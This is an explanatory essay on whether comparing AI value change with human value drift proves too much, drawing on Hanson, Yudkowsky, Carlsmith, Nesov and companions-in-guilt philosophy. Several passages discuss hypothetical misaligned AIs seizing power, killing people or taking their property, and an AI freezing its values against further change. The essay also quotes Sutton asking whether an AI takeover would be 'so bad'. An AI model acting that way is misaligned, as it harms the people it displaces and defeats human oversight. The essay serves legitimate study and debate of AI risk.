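# Does comparing AI value change with human value drift prove too much?

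## The comparison between AI and future generations, and the two objections to it

Many people in the debate over AI risk fear that advanced AIs will come to run the world and want different things from humans. Some critics reply that future people will also want different things, with or without AI, and that hardly anyone regards this as a disaster. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University who worked as an AI researcher from 1984 to 1993, has argued this at length. Two objections hold that this comparison between AI and future generations proves too much. The first is that if the two cases are alike, anyone who fears AIs must apparently also fear their own distant descendants. The second is that anyone untroubled by those descendants must then apparently accept any successor, however horrible.

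### Terms

*Value drift* is change over time in what a population or its successors want for its own sake, when that change did not come from reflection they would endorse. Frank Lantz, in *Tales from the Drift Wars*, paraphrased several conversations in which Hanson gave examples. People today no longer worship the gods of the ancients, they talk back to authority, and they care more about romance and less about family devotion. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, answered that much ancient worship was a transaction. A Greek who prayed to Apollo for practical reasons would stop on learning that prayer had no practical use, but that would be a change in belief about means, which is not drift. Hanson replied that most people do not hold their attitudes to marriage, war or death as means to anything, so changes in those attitudes are better candidates for drift.

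Someone's values *on reflection* are the values they would hold after learning more and thinking longer in ways they accept. The standard example is Aristotle, who defended slavery. Joe Carlsmith, in *Does AI risk "other" the AIs?*, recounts the traditional story that Aristotle would have given up this view if someone had explained to him why it was wrong. If so, preventing abolition would have been a mistake by the values Aristotle would have held on reflection. Hanson doubts that reasoning explains much of the change in values since then, and how much of that change counts as drift depends partly on whether he is right.

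A *misaligned AI* is one whose aims differ from those its makers or humanity would want it to have. LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, reports that people commonly describe alignment as the challenge of getting AI systems to act according to human intentions or values. The standard example of failure is the paperclipper, an imaginary AI that turns everything it can reach into paperclips.

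Value drift and AI misalignment can occur separately. One commenter on *Robin Hanson and I talk about AI risk*, a post about a conversation between Hanson and the AI researcher Katja Grace, points out that values would keep drifting even if AIs were as well aligned as humans are. A faithful AI might also slow drift. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) models a population in which everyone has a personal AI assistant. At each step, the assistant's estimate of its user's values moves part of the way towards the user's current values, and the user's values move part of the way towards that estimate. An assistant that learns slowly but influences its user strongly can keep the user close to old values after circumstances have changed, which the paper calls value lock-in.

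An *emulation*, or *em*, is a working software copy of a particular human brain. If a firm could scan a good engineer's brain and run the scan on a computer, it could make a thousand copies of her, speed them up and edit them. Nobody can do this yet. Ems matter here because they fall between AIs and future generations. They run on artificial hardware, as AIs do, but each starts out with the mind of an actual person.

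### Hanson's argument of 2023

In the spring of 2023, when ChatGPT had made many people think human-level AI was near, Hanson argued that the human future was never going to be "aligned". His argument has three assumptions and a conclusion.

1. Humans are culturally plastic: different cultures can lead them to want very different things.
2. Over the last 100,000 years cultures have changed greatly, at rates that roughly track technological and economic change.
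3. Those rates will probably rise more than fiftyfold in the next century or so.
4. So our descendants will probably soon have very different values, beliefs and behaviour. They will be "unaligned" with us even if AI plays no part.

The evidence for plasticity comes mostly from anthropology. Hanson's *How Plastic Are Values?* (2015) takes several examples from a book by Joseph Henrich, who studies cultural evolution. The most striking is the chili pepper. Capsaicin, the plant's chemical defence, activates a pain channel in mammals, yet about a quarter of the world's adults regularly eat chili peppers. Children gradually come to like the burn, without pressure, because they want to be like people they admire. Hanson adds that preferences are not completely plastic, and that there are probably things culture cannot make us like. Someone who thinks those limits are tight can accept the chili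 pepper example and still expect people a thousand years from now to care about much of what we care about.

Hanson links culture to technology by pointing to the shift from forager values to farmer values, and to a partial return to forager values as people have grown richer. In a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, Ben Garfinkel gives a similar account of this history, in which nobody decided that farming would replace hunting and gathering, that slavery would become common or that social hierarchies would become stricter. He guesses that if technology and the economy had not changed, the average society of 1000 AD would have differed less than half as much from that of 10,000 BC. He thinks technological changes caused the changes in values to a significant degree, and that values would "certainly not" drift arbitrarily far without new technology.

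The assumption about growth is the shakiest of the three. It goes back to Hanson's (1998) *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, which fitted curves to 54 estimates of world economic output since two million BC. In the model Hanson prefers, history has three modes of exponential growth. Output doubled every 224,000 years under hunting and every 909 years under farming, and it will double about every six years once industry fully takes over. Output was doubling roughly every 15 years when the paper was written, which the model treats as part of a slow transition. If another mode follows and speeds up growth by as much as the earlier ones did, output would double every one to two and a half weeks.

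Starting from a doubling time of 15 years, a fiftyfold rise means doubling about every three and a half months, so that forecast easily meets the threshold. A second model in the same paper fits the data almost as well and gives four possible values for the next doubling time: about 18 days, five weeks, one year and four years. The one-year and four-year values are too slow to meet the threshold.

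Forecasts for AI disagree at least as much. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) compares several scenarios. In one, drawn from the economist Daron Acemoglu, AI adds about 0.12% a year to growth, while the forecaster Leopold Aschenbrenner expects growth could reach 30% a year or more by the end of the decade. Even at 30%, output takes over two and a half years to double, about six times as fast as Hanson's 15-year baseline. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that industrial output could double every few years, or even months, once robots can do the work of human hands. If the slow forecasts are right, Hanson would have to drop the word "soon", but most of his argument would stand. Values would still drift, but over many more centuries, and nobody alive today would live to see the result.

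The argument so far concerns only humans. To reach a verdict on AI, Hanson also needs the *parity claim*, that value change through AI is not relevantly different from value change among human generations. He put it most strongly in Quillette's *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (2023), where he called future AIs "literally our descendants". He counts as "genes" whatever parts of us code for our descendants' behaviour, so by his definition most human genes now lie in culture. He argues that because people are giving AIs a share of that culture, from friendship and music to law and markets, AIs will tend to pass it on. AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* records a more cautious version, in which he does not think AI is likely to destroy much more future value than other future scenarios would.

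Carlsmith points out that parity requires AIs to turn out more like us than people worried about AI expect, and future humans to turn out less like us. Cultural plasticity and fast growth support only the claim about humans. For the claim about AIs, Hanson relies on companies shaping them to fit human jobs. Carlsmith finds this inference hasty, because an AI can fit a job without sharing the values of the people who used to do it.

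### The two reductios

A *reductio ad absurdum* refutes a claim by showing that it leads to a conclusion its defenders cannot accept. The first reductio is aimed at people who fear AIs for having different values.

1. Suppose it would be a catastrophe for AIs to shape the future, because their values would differ from ours.
2. The values of our descendants will differ from ours too, and so will those of ems in a competitive economy.
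3. Then it would be a catastrophe for our descendants, or for ems, to shape the future.
4. It would not be.
5. So the difference in values does not make an AI future a catastrophe.

Hanson observes, in a passage that a reader quotes to Garfinkel, that ems would inherit human plasticity and that direct changes to their brains might increase it, so ems belong in line 2.

The second reductio is aimed at people who, like Hanson, are willing to let values drift.

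1. Suppose it is acceptable for our descendants to shape the future, although their values will differ from ours.
2. Then a difference in values is never a reason to object to a successor.
3. Then the values of a paperclipper, or of an AI that tries to create as much suffering as possible, are no reason to object to it.
4. They plainly are.
5. So it is not acceptable for our descendants to shape the future with values that differ from ours.

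Lantz paraphrases Grace as telling Hanson that he sounds "in favor of any old thing" because so much will change anyway. A commenter on their conversation asks more bluntly whether the impermanence of our values means we should be fairly relaxed about being murdered by "SquiggleBots", AIs that care only about something as pointless as squiggles.

Line 2 of the second reductio contains an extra step, from "this much drift is acceptable" to "any drift is acceptable", which does not generally follow. Parents who can live with their daughter changing her religion have not agreed to her becoming a torturer. Hanson does say something that might justify this step. Suppose a person does not mind losing a favourite song so long as hip hop survives, or losing hip hop so long as there is music, or even losing music so long as people enjoy something equally difficult and expressive. Hanson can find no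 principle for where to stop. But people often lack a principle for drawing a line and still know that some cases are well beyond it. Hanson does not embrace the paperclipper either, and calls it implausible because he cannot imagine the evolutionary conditions that would favour one.

The step is harder to resist for anyone who also believes, as Hanson asks Grace to concede, that human values could change to an arbitrary degree. If they accept all human drift and think it has no limit, they have already accepted "any drift". Garfinkel's "certainly not" is therefore relevant to this argument as well as to history.

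### One inconsistent triad

Both reductios rest on the same three claims, which cannot all be true:

- **A.** AI value change would be a catastrophe.
- **B.** Human drift is relevantly the same.
- **C.** Human drift is not a catastrophe.

Any two of these claims rule out the third. The first reductio is that A and B together imply that C is false, which is absurd, so A should be rejected. The second is that B and C together imply that A is false, which is also absurd, at least where the AI is a paperclipper. Logic alone does not settle which claim to reject, and the main positions in the debate differ on this.

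Hanson and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, both give up A, but for different reasons. Hanson expects AIs to inherit much of what we care about, whereas Sutton has asked whether it would be "so bad" even if AIs took over and killed us all. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares quote Sutton in *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, a companion page to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

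Yudkowsky and Soares give up B. They would find a civilisation locked forever into 21st-century values "outright dystopian", so they want values to keep changing. They also expect a superintelligence built on the present course to produce horrors. Mowshowitz agrees with them. In Lantz's paraphrase, he would be "mostly fine" with a galaxy-wide civilisation with the values of China in 2000 BC, and he attributes this to something about biological humans that AIs need not share.

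The remaining option is to give up C and treat human drift as a danger in its own right. A commenter on the Hanson–Grace conversation describes drift as the misalignment of future society with present society, and compares overlooking it to overlooking that ageing is a problem. The commenter would delay significant drift until people learn to judge which directions of change are desirable, even if that takes far longer than a decade.

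### Two fears

"Catastrophe" in the triad can refer to two different fears, and participants in the debate often conflate them. One is that AIs will kill the people now alive or take what they own. The other is that the long-run future will hold little of value. Either could come true without the other. AIs might give every living person a comfortable pension, then fill the galaxies with something like the puppet shows in a parable by Soares, which are endlessly varied but have no audience and no performers who feel anything. Or AIs might seize power by force, and centuries later their successors might build a civilisation we would admire.

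The history of values is little help in judging the fear that AIs will kill people or take their property. The Victorians came to disagree with the Georgians without dispossessing them. Values mostly drift as one generation dies and another grows up, while law and the balance of force protect the living from stronger newcomers. Hanson takes the same approach in Quillette's *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (2023), where he remarks that working adults could in principle kill all the retirees and take their property. He thinks that threats of punishment and the fear of becoming the next target do more than altruism to prevent this, and he expects the same incentives to restrain AIs. Carlsmith doubts that they would still do so once AIs held most of the hard power. Someone could agree with Carlsmith on this, accept everything Hanson says about cultural change, and oppose building such AIs solely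 for fear of being killed.

If growth were fast enough, human value drift could also raise this fear. At fifty times the present pace, twenty years would bring as much change as a thousand years bring now, and people with the old values would have to live alongside much more powerful people with the new ones. Hanson admits that the older generation could not then be sure of a peaceful retirement, even without AIs.

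The comparison bears directly on the fear that AI would deprive the long-run future of its value, because that loss has to be measured against what the future would have held without AI. Garfinkel thinks that while competition or random drift remains strong, "no generation ever really gets to choose the future", which makes it unclear what we would lose by "losing control" of it. If human values will drift far even without AI, then AI adds less harm than it seems to.

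That may be little comfort, since both futures could be bad. Some think value is fragile, meaning that a future optimised for values even slightly different from ours would contain almost nothing we care about. On that view, even modest drift could be ruinous. Carlsmith accepts Hanson's facts for the sake of argument and supposes that humans will drift until they are as alien to us as paperclippers. He writes that anyone who cares whether the future has value would then need more control over where human values go. That conclusion makes him uneasy, and he thinks Hanson is right to notice the same unease about efforts to control the values of AIs.

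## When proving too much refutes an argument

An argument proves too much when the same reasoning would also establish something false. In an example from Slate Star Codex's *Proving Too Much* (2013), someone tells an atheist that atheism is untenable because nobody can disprove the existence of God. The atheist answers that nobody can disprove the existence of Bigfoot either, and that this doesn't oblige anyone to believe in Bigfoot. Mizrahi, in *On Proving Too Much*, found this kind of objection in several nineteenth-century handbooks of logic and rhetoric, one of which repeats the maxim that whoever proves too much proves nothing.

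The atheist in this example does not have to say what is wrong with the argument about God. That makes the objection easy to use, but it also lets people agree that an argument proves too much and still disagree about what to give up.

### Gaunilo's island

The classic case comes from the eleventh century. Anselm, a monk who later became Archbishop of Canterbury, tried to prove by reason alone that God exists. Mizrahi reconstructs the proof roughly as follows:

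1. By definition, God is the greatest conceivable being.
2. A God who did not exist would not be the greatest conceivable being, because it is greater to exist than not to exist.
3. So God exists.

Around 1079, according to *Anselm's debate with Gaunilo*, Gaunilo, a monk of Marmoutier, answered Anselm's proof of God's existence with a parody. Suppose someone describes to Gaunilo an island more excellent than any other land, and he understands the description. The speaker then tells him he can no longer doubt that the island exists, since an island that did not exist would be less excellent than one that did. Speaks (2005), in *Gaunilo's reply to Anselm*, points out that Anselm's proof was itself a reductio, aimed at the atheist, and that Gaunilo in effect offered a reductio of the proof.

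Nobody concludes that the island exists, so the parody must contain a mistake. If Anselm's proof has the same form, it must contain one too. But the parody doesn't show where the mistake is. Mizrahi distinguishes three possibilities: if the argument's form is valid, one of its premises is false; if its premises are true, the form is invalid; or the premises may give the conclusion some support without settling the matter. Later critics of Anselm had to look for the mistake. Kant, for instance, blamed the assumption that existence is a quality that can make a thing greater.

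Gary Drescher, whom the writer Gwern quotes in the essay *One Man's Modus Ponens*, distinguishes two ways to rebut an argument. You *counter* it by giving an argument for the opposite conclusion, and you *invalidate* it by finding the false premise or faulty step. Kant tried to invalidate Anselm's proof. Gaunilo's parody does neither, since it is not an argument that God does not exist and does not identify the faulty step. Drescher warns that two people who only counter each other can go on forever.

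Mizrahi's distinction matters for the fear of AI. Some people hold that a difference in values guarantees a catastrophe. Their premise is false if our descendants' values will differ from ours and no catastrophe will follow. Others hold only that a difference in values is a warning sign. The example of our descendants shows only that this sign is fallible. It can still be useful, just as doctors still take temperatures even though some fevers have harmless causes.

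Anselm's defenders could also deny that the parody has the same form as the proof. Danielyan's *On behalf of St Anselm* describes a recent round of this dispute. Alvin Plantinga argued that the qualities that make an island great have no maximum. However many palm trees an island has, it could have one more, so "the greatest conceivable island" makes no more sense than "the largest number". Brian Garrett replied that, properly understood, those qualities do have a maximum, and described a perfect island by listing ideal qualities. More than nine hundred years after Gaunilo, philosophers still disagreed about whether God and the island are alike in the respect on which the proof depends.

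### Companions in guilt

Moral philosophers call this kind of reasoning the *companions in guilt* strategy, after a remark by J. L. Mackie. Mackie defended a *moral error theory*, according to which moral judgements are claims about moral facts, but no such facts exist, so the judgements are systematically mistaken. He advised his opponents to look for companions in guilt, meaning other beliefs that share the suspicious features of moral beliefs but that people are unwilling to give up. Hallvard Lillehammer's encyclopedia entry, *Companions in Guilt Strategy*, describes uses of the strategy across philosophy, and *Companions in Guilt Arguments in Metaethics* (Cowie and Cosker-Rowland, 2020) collects new papers on it.

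The editors' *Introduction* begins with a toy example. Someone argues that there are no moral facts because people disagree so much about morality. But people also disagree about the age of the Earth, which scientists put at about 4.5 billion years and young-Earth creationists at about 6,000, and there is still a fact about its age. So disagreement alone cannot show that there are no moral facts.

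Terence Cuneo gives a more serious version in *The Normative Web* (2007), which James Lenman reviewed for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. Cuneo's companions are *epistemic facts*, facts about what we have reason to believe. Moral facts look suspicious because they bind people whatever they want, fit badly into a scientific picture of the world, and are something people keep disagreeing about. Cuneo argues that epistemic facts have all these features too. Anyone who rejects moral facts on these grounds must therefore also reject epistemic facts, and then nobody has a reason to believe anything, including the moral error theory.

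The first reductio has the same structure. The accusation is that AI value change would be a catastrophe because it would bring different values, and the companion is human value drift. Cowie and Cosker-Rowland say that such an argument needs two claims. The *companionship claim* is that the accusation also applies to the companion. Here, this is the parity claim. The *costliness claim* is that accepting the accusation against the companion would be unacceptable or too implausible. Here, this is the claim that human drift is not a catastrophe. Each standard reply denies one of these claims.

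One reply is that the companions differ. Lenman is tempted to give this reply to Cuneo. Smoke may be a reason to believe there is a fire only in the sense that it makes a fire more probable, which is an ordinary fact about the world. Fletcher (2009), in *Uneasy Companions*, suggests another difference. Cultures have very different moral norms, but it is hard to imagine a coherent set of norms about evidence that is fundamentally unlike ours.

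Lillehammer, in *Companions in guilt*, uses an invented animal to explain why a shared feature may not be enough. A "gird" is a silvery bird with gills. Someone who believes in girds tries to persuade a sceptic by pointing out that many familiar animals, namely fish, have gills. This fails because gills are odd in an animal that spends its life in the air, even though they are normal in one that lives in water. Different values might likewise be harmless in successors who resemble us in most other ways but dangerous in successors who do not.

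Cowie (2014), in *Why Companions in Guilt Arguments Won't Work*, thinks the trouble is more general. We need a reason to think the companion is innocent. Cuneo's reason is partly that denying epistemic facts seems self-defeating. But denying moral facts is not self-defeating, so this defence does not extend to morality. If we found a defence that covered both, Cowie argues, we could use it to defend morality directly, and the comparison would be unnecessary.

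The same dilemma arises for AI. Most people are calm about their descendants' values, perhaps because those descendants will be human and parents will help teach them. If so, the defence does not automatically extend to AIs. Or perhaps people are calm because any intelligent being tends to find worthwhile things to care about. That would cover AIs too, but someone who believed it could say so about AIs without mentioning descendants.

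Cosker-Rowland (2016), in *Rescuing Companions in Guilt Arguments*, answers that the comparison works if the accused and the companion are instances of fundamentally the same thing. Suppose a parent comes home from a small South Pacific island and finds that a very young daughter can answer every question about it. Even if the parent somehow knows that there is no explanation for this, it would be unreasonable to keep doubting that she will get the next question about the island right, though still reasonable to doubt fortune-tellers. If AI value change and human drift are fundamentally the same process, as Hanson suggests when he calls AIs our descendants, then the AI case is like the next question about the island. If they are merely similar, it may be more like the fortune-tellers.

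The other standard reply is to accept the argument's conclusion in both cases. Moral error theorists often give this reply. *Good News for Moral Error Theorists*, another paper by Cowie, gives the example of a traveller who sees on a departure board that her train leaves at 8:25. She seems to have a reason to believe this, whatever she wants to believe. An error theorist can deny that she has such a reason, while agreeing that the board makes an 8:25 departure more probable. Error theorists already deny that it is wrong to torture the innocent, so this further denial is unlikely to put them off. Luke Elson, who reviewed the 2020 collection for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, expects that most error theorists would be delighted to reject judgements about beauty as well. In the debate over AI, people who think human value drift is also a catastrophe give the same reply.

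### Running an argument backwards

Cuneo and an error theorist who gives the "both guilty" reply agree that if there are no moral facts, there are no epistemic facts. Cuneo is sure that there are epistemic facts, so he infers that there are moral facts. The error theorist is sure that there are no moral facts, so she infers that there are no epistemic facts. Both inferences are valid. Hers is *modus ponens* (if P then Q; P; so Q) and his is *modus tollens* (if P then Q; not Q; so not P). Philosophers describe this kind of disagreement with the saying that one man's modus ponens is another man's modus tollens.

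The first reductio can backfire on its defenders in the same way. Suppose Hanson convinces someone worried about AI that AI value change and human value drift are alike. He hopes she will stop worrying about AIs, but she can just as validly start worrying about her descendants.

Sometimes an implication that seems to refute a theory turns out to be a discovery. Gwern's essay quotes the philosopher Alex Rosenberg on Einstein's objection in the 1930s that quantum mechanics implied "spooky action at a distance", which Einstein thought absurd. Decades later, experiments vindicated quantum mechanics, and physicists now call the effect entanglement. Einstein had correctly identified what the theory implied, but the implication did not refute it.

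In other cases, standing firm is sensible. G. E. Moore answered sceptics about the external world by holding up a hand. He was more certain that he had a hand than of any premise in their arguments. But a stubborn enough person can protect any belief this way, so it matters whether the certainty is justified.

A reductio succeeds if the unwelcome conclusion follows from the original argument's premises alone, and we are more certain that the conclusion is false than that the premises are all true. Even then, we know only that at least one premise is false. To refute a particular premise, we must also be more certain of the others than of that one.

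### A worked example

For example, suppose a woman has never noticed that the three claims in the triad conflict. Her *credence* (degree of belief, from 0 to 1) is 0.9 in A, that AI value change would be a catastrophe; 0.7 in B, the parity claim; and 0.8 in C, that human drift is not a catastrophe. For simplicity, suppose she also treats the three claims as independent.

Her credence that all three are true is then 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.504. When she learns that they cannot all be true, she has to rule out that possibility and scale up the remaining 0.496 to 1. Her credence in A becomes (0.9 − 0.504) / 0.496, or about 0.80. The same calculation gives about 0.40 for B and 0.60 for C.

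She began with doubts of 0.1 about A, 0.3 about B and 0.2 about C. Dividing each by 0.496 roughly doubles it, to 0.2, 0.6 and 0.4. Her confidence therefore falls most in parity, the claim she doubted most at the start.

Now suppose that she had started out much more confident of parity, at 0.95, and had held the same views about A and C.

| Claim | If parity starts at 0.7 | If parity starts at 0.95 |
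|---|---|---|
| A. AI value change would be a catastrophe | 0.90 → 0.80 | 0.90 → 0.68 |
| B. Human drift is relevantly the same | 0.70 → 0.40 | 0.95 → 0.84 |
| C. Human drift is not a catastrophe | 0.80 → 0.60 | 0.80 → 0.37 |

With parity at 0.7, her initial credence that A and B are both true is 0.63, lower than the 0.8 she gives to C, so the first reductio shows her that A and B are probably not both true. But it mostly undermines parity, and she remains afraid of AI. With parity at 0.95, her credence in A and B together is about 0.86, which is higher than 0.8, so the reductio fails and she comes to think that human drift probably is a catastrophe. Her greater confidence in parity leaves her somewhat less afraid of AIs than she would be at 0.7, but much more afraid of her descendants.

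The first reductio works as Hanson would like only if she starts with more doubt about AI. If she gives A a probability of 0.6 and each of the others 0.9, A falls to about 0.22 and the others only to about 0.81.

The three claims are not independent. For example, anyone who thinks that value is fragile has a reason both to believe A and to doubt C. But this affects only the size of the changes. If any claim is false, the three don't all hold, so learning that they don't all hold multiplies her doubt about each claim by the same factor. The claim she doubted most at the start will therefore always lose the most credence.

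### False conclusions and uncomfortable ones

She has to set her initial confidence in C before doing the calculation, by deciding whether the unwelcome conclusion is false or merely uncomfortable.

Gwern's essay borrows two examples from the mathematician Timothy Gowers. One supposes that a fraction p/q, with p and q whole numbers, solves x² = 2. Then p² = 2q². But 2 divides any square an even number of times, so it divides p² an even number of times and 2q² an odd number of times. That is impossible because p² and 2q² are equal, so no such fraction exists.

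Suppose that x² = −1 has a solution. The solution cannot be positive or negative, because its square would then be positive, and it cannot be zero. Mathematicians kept the solution, called it *i*, and accepted that some numbers are not positive, negative or zero. They could do this because *i* conflicts only with an expectation people had formed from more familiar numbers, whereas a whole number that was both even and odd would contradict arithmetic.

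Moral arguments can be harder to sort in this way. Some people say it is wrong to eat dogs because dogs are intelligent and can suffer. Pigs are also intelligent and can suffer. Someone who eats pork may object that the argument proves too much, while a vegetarian will conclude that eating pigs is wrong too. Wanting to keep eating pork is not evidence for either side.

The first reductio works only if it is absurd to call a future shaped by our descendants a catastrophe. How absurd that is depends on which descendants we mean. Almost everyone is confident that a future shaped by their grandchildren will be fine. But their grandchildren's values will probably be much closer to theirs than a paperclipper's would be, so this confidence gives them little reason to be confident about an AI. Descendants a hundred thousand years from now might have values as strange as an AI's. They would be a better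 comparison, but it is also much less obvious that a future they shaped would be good. Hanson needs descendants who are strange enough to resemble AIs but whose future we can still be confident is not a catastrophe.

The second reductio has the opposite problem. It concludes that we cannot object even to the values of an AI bent on causing suffering, which is about as clearly false as any moral claim can be. But this conclusion follows only if accepting some drift commits us to accepting any drift, so the reductio does not meet the first condition unless someone can defend that step.

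## How early AI-risk debates handled drifting human values, 2008 to 2013

Hanson was comparing AIs with descendants fifteen years before his Quillette articles. He did so in November and December 2008, in a debate with Yudkowsky, who then wrote for the same blog. They mainly argued about whether a single AI could improve itself so fast that it would take over the world, which they called a "foom". Yudkowsky thought it might take a week, though two years would also have been fast enough for his argument. Hanson thought such rapid growth very unlikely and expected many competing machines, none far ahead of the rest. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky 2013) republished the posts with some of their comments on each other.

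The dispute about speed was also about whether future values would be determined by the goals of a single AI that takes over or by centuries of competition among millions of minds.

### Two visions of heritage

In a post called "Two Visions Of Heritage", published on 9 December 2008, Hanson described a future shaped by competition. He saw our inheritance as a stock of innovations in cells, in minds and in the habits of hunting, farming and industry. Competition produced these innovations, which carry beliefs and values with them. Older layers of innovation improve more slowly, so people switch to newer ones when they can. Farming replaced hunting, and within a century people might exchange biological brains for computer hardware and become emulated minds, or "ems". Later they might move the contents of those minds into new designs, creating AIs. Hanson expected beliefs and values to keep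 changing throughout.

The AIs in this story start out as human minds, so it is fairly natural to call them descendants. The word fits less easily when engineers build an AI from scratch, the case that worried Yudkowsky.

Hanson contrasted this with what he took to be Yudkowsky's vision, in which a small team of geniuses creates a godlike AI that forever loves whatever they told it to love. Yudkowsky replied that this description did not represent his views "even poorly". He then turned to Hanson's remark about changing values and said that Hanson did not seem upset by the prospect. He asked Hanson for an example of a change that might occur, and whether there were any changes Hanson would refuse to accept or would regard as a disaster. He also asked what good things Hanson expected the future to contain even if almost nobody in it valued them.

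The last question rests on an argument about *utility functions*, which score possible outcomes by how much someone wants them. If hardly anyone in the future shares your utility function, you would expect that future to score badly on it, because people will be pursuing other things. You could avoid this conclusion by naming something you value that almost any agent would bring about anyway. If you can't, Yudkowsky wrote, the future you are describing is "empty of value", and we should take almost any risk to prevent it.

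Hanson replied briefly that he was describing the universe as it is, not as he wanted it to be. His example of a changed value was ems who are only mildly upset at death when many other recent copies of them are still alive. He could see why they would feel that way, and it did not seem terrible to him.

Hanson's em example is a weak case of value drift. Suppose an em (a brain emulation) copies itself at noon and someone deletes the original at one o'clock. If the em regards the copy as itself, it has lost an hour of memories, which many people who are terrified of death would accept. They and the em may both want to go on living, and differ only in how much they stand to lose. An em that did not care whether any copy survived would be a clearer case of drift, but Hanson's example depends on the surviving copies. Hanson had already argued about ems with Carl Shulman, who contributed guest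 posts to the debate.

When Hanson said that the ems' attitude did not seem terrible, he was judging it by his own present values, and other changes could presumably fail the same test. This helps him against the second reductio, because someone who judges each change separately has not agreed to accept them all. Naming changes he would reject would have helped him more, but he did not name any.

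Hanson also didn't say in 2008 what would make the future good. Yudkowsky was asking what the future would be worth if Hanson's forecast came true. Hanson's distinction between forecasting and approving doesn't answer that, though it is a fair defence against anyone who accuses him of wanting values to drift. By 2023 he had come closer to an answer, saying that AIs would inherit friendship, music, law and markets from us.

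### What Yudkowsky wanted instead

Two days later Yudkowsky wrote that he wanted an AI to work out what humanity as a whole would want on reflection, and to act on the parts with the most coherent support. He did not want programmers to give it their personal values, or any list of things they thought good, such as libertarianism or making people happy. Under this plan human values could end up a long way from those of 2008, provided they changed in a way people would accept.

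The same list includes drift as something that could go wrong inside an AI. In this scenario, researchers with shallow insight build a system that can improve itself. It makes haphazard changes, some of which accidentally alter its values, and eventually becomes clever enough to protect its values from further change. For Yudkowsky, the danger was that the values would drift before they were frozen. He did not object to the freezing itself, since the AI he wanted would never make a change to itself that might alter its internal values.

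Hanson objected that wanting an AI that follows such a procedure is still wanting something, and that many people would see an attempt to build an AI that takes over the world as an act of war against them. Yudkowsky compared himself to someone who divides a pie into three fair shares. That person is doing what they want, but they are not morally equivalent to someone who takes the whole pie. The comparison is a good answer to the charge of selfishness, but a weaker answer to people who object that nobody asked for their consent.

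On 15 December Yudkowsky asked Hanson what he would do with unlimited power. Hanson said he would think very carefully, and would probably start by deciding whom to ask for advice. He didn't know what he would conclude. He approved of Yudkowsky working on plans for such power. His only objection was that people who overestimated the chance of needing those plans would neglect other problems.

When Yudkowsky offered him control over the future in a thought experiment, Hanson said he would stop to reflect rather than leave the outcome to competition. That is fairly close to what Yudkowsky wanted an AI to do on everyone's behalf. At this stage, Hanson seems to have been calm about drift at least partly because he thought nobody was likely to get that much control.

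### Value deathism

The subject came up again in the autumn of 2010, when the AI researcher Ben Goertzel published *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*. The Singularity Institute, where Yudkowsky worked, argued that people who built advanced AI without a design they could prove safe would very probably end humanity. Goertzel (2010) complained that nobody had written out a clear argument for this, so he constructed one. Its premises were that most possible minds would not fit well with complex and fragile human values, and that an AI without a proven design would probably become superhuman too quickly for anyone to correct it. He granted that the conclusion followed from these premises, but he did not accept them.

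In his post *Goertzel on Friendly AI*, Hanson quoted Goertzel's reasons at length. Goertzel doubted that human value was particularly fragile. It had changed over time, it already took many forms, and it would probably go on evolving together with AI. He took this as a sign that it was fairly robust. But the changes so far may all have been mild, and mild changes don't show whether human value would survive a severe one.

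Hanson agreed that there was no need to panic, although his forecast was bleaker. He thought uncontrolled evolution in a competitive world would inevitably produce creatures with values different from ours who behaved in ways we dislike. In that sense, he even considered a fast takeoff to unfriendly AI likely. But he thought it was "ok (if not ideal)" for our descendants' values to deviate from ours, as ours have from our ancestors'. He considered it more dangerous overall to try to set up a world government soon to prevent this.

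Hanson made two separate claims here, that the drift is acceptable and that preventing it would do more harm than good. Someone can believe the second without the first, just as a surgeon can decide that removing a tumour is too dangerous without thinking the tumour is harmless.

Vladimir Nesov, a contributor to the forum LessWrong, attacked the claim that drift is acceptable. He compared it to *deathism*, his word for how people who believe that death is almost impossible to avoid persuade themselves that it is an illusion or a good thing. Our beliefs about whether we can avoid death and whether it is bad should not influence each other. Nesov thought that Goertzel and Hanson were making the same mistake about the loss of our values, and he called it "value deathism".

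Nesov argued that the speed of the change makes no difference to what we lose. The future would not be optimised for what we care about if an AI with alien values took over tomorrow, or if our descendants' values gradually became just as alien. People find the gradual version easier to excuse because it looks normal. He admitted that drift might be impossible to prevent, but said this would not make it acceptable.

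Nesov rejected the triad's claim that human drift is not a catastrophe, and he readily asserted the conclusion that was supposed to refute people like him. Bostrom had already argued in 2004 that unchecked human evolution could end in catastrophe.

In the discussion that followed, Nesov said that drift was bad "pretty much by definition". Part of this really is a matter of definition. Let *U* be our utility function and *V* that of our successors. Of all the futures that someone could bring about, let *x* be the best according to *U* and *y* the best according to *V*. Then

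*U*(*x*) ≥ *U*(*y*),

because by our standards no available future is better than *x*. For the same reason *V*(*y*) ≥ *V*(*x*), so our successors could complain in the same way about a future arranged to suit us.

The inequality leaves open how much worse *y* is. If our successors' favourite future also contained a great deal of what we love, the difference might be small. One reader took Nesov to mean that the difference was astronomically large. That claim does not follow from any definition and requires something like the fragility of value, which Goertzel had denied.

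The size of the loss also affects Hanson's point about world government. Suppose, with invented numbers, that by our standards the best future is worth 100 and a future of unchecked drift is worth 60, and that a world government set up to prevent drift has an even chance of producing the best future or a tyranny worth nothing. Attempting it is worth 0.5 × 100 = 50 on average, so we would do better to let values drift. If the drifting future were worth only 5, we should make the attempt. Hanson could therefore concede to Nesov that drift is a loss and still oppose a world government, as long as he did not think the loss was too large.

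### Objections to Nesov

Some people who replied to Nesov did not think he could separate what is desirable from what is possible. One imagined a person whose ultimate goal is to square the circle using Euclidean geometry, and said that on learning this is impossible, the person should stop trying and even stop wanting to. That may be good advice about geometry, but it is less convincing about losses. Parents of a child with an incurable disease may have to accept that they can do nothing, but they can still think the disease is terrible.

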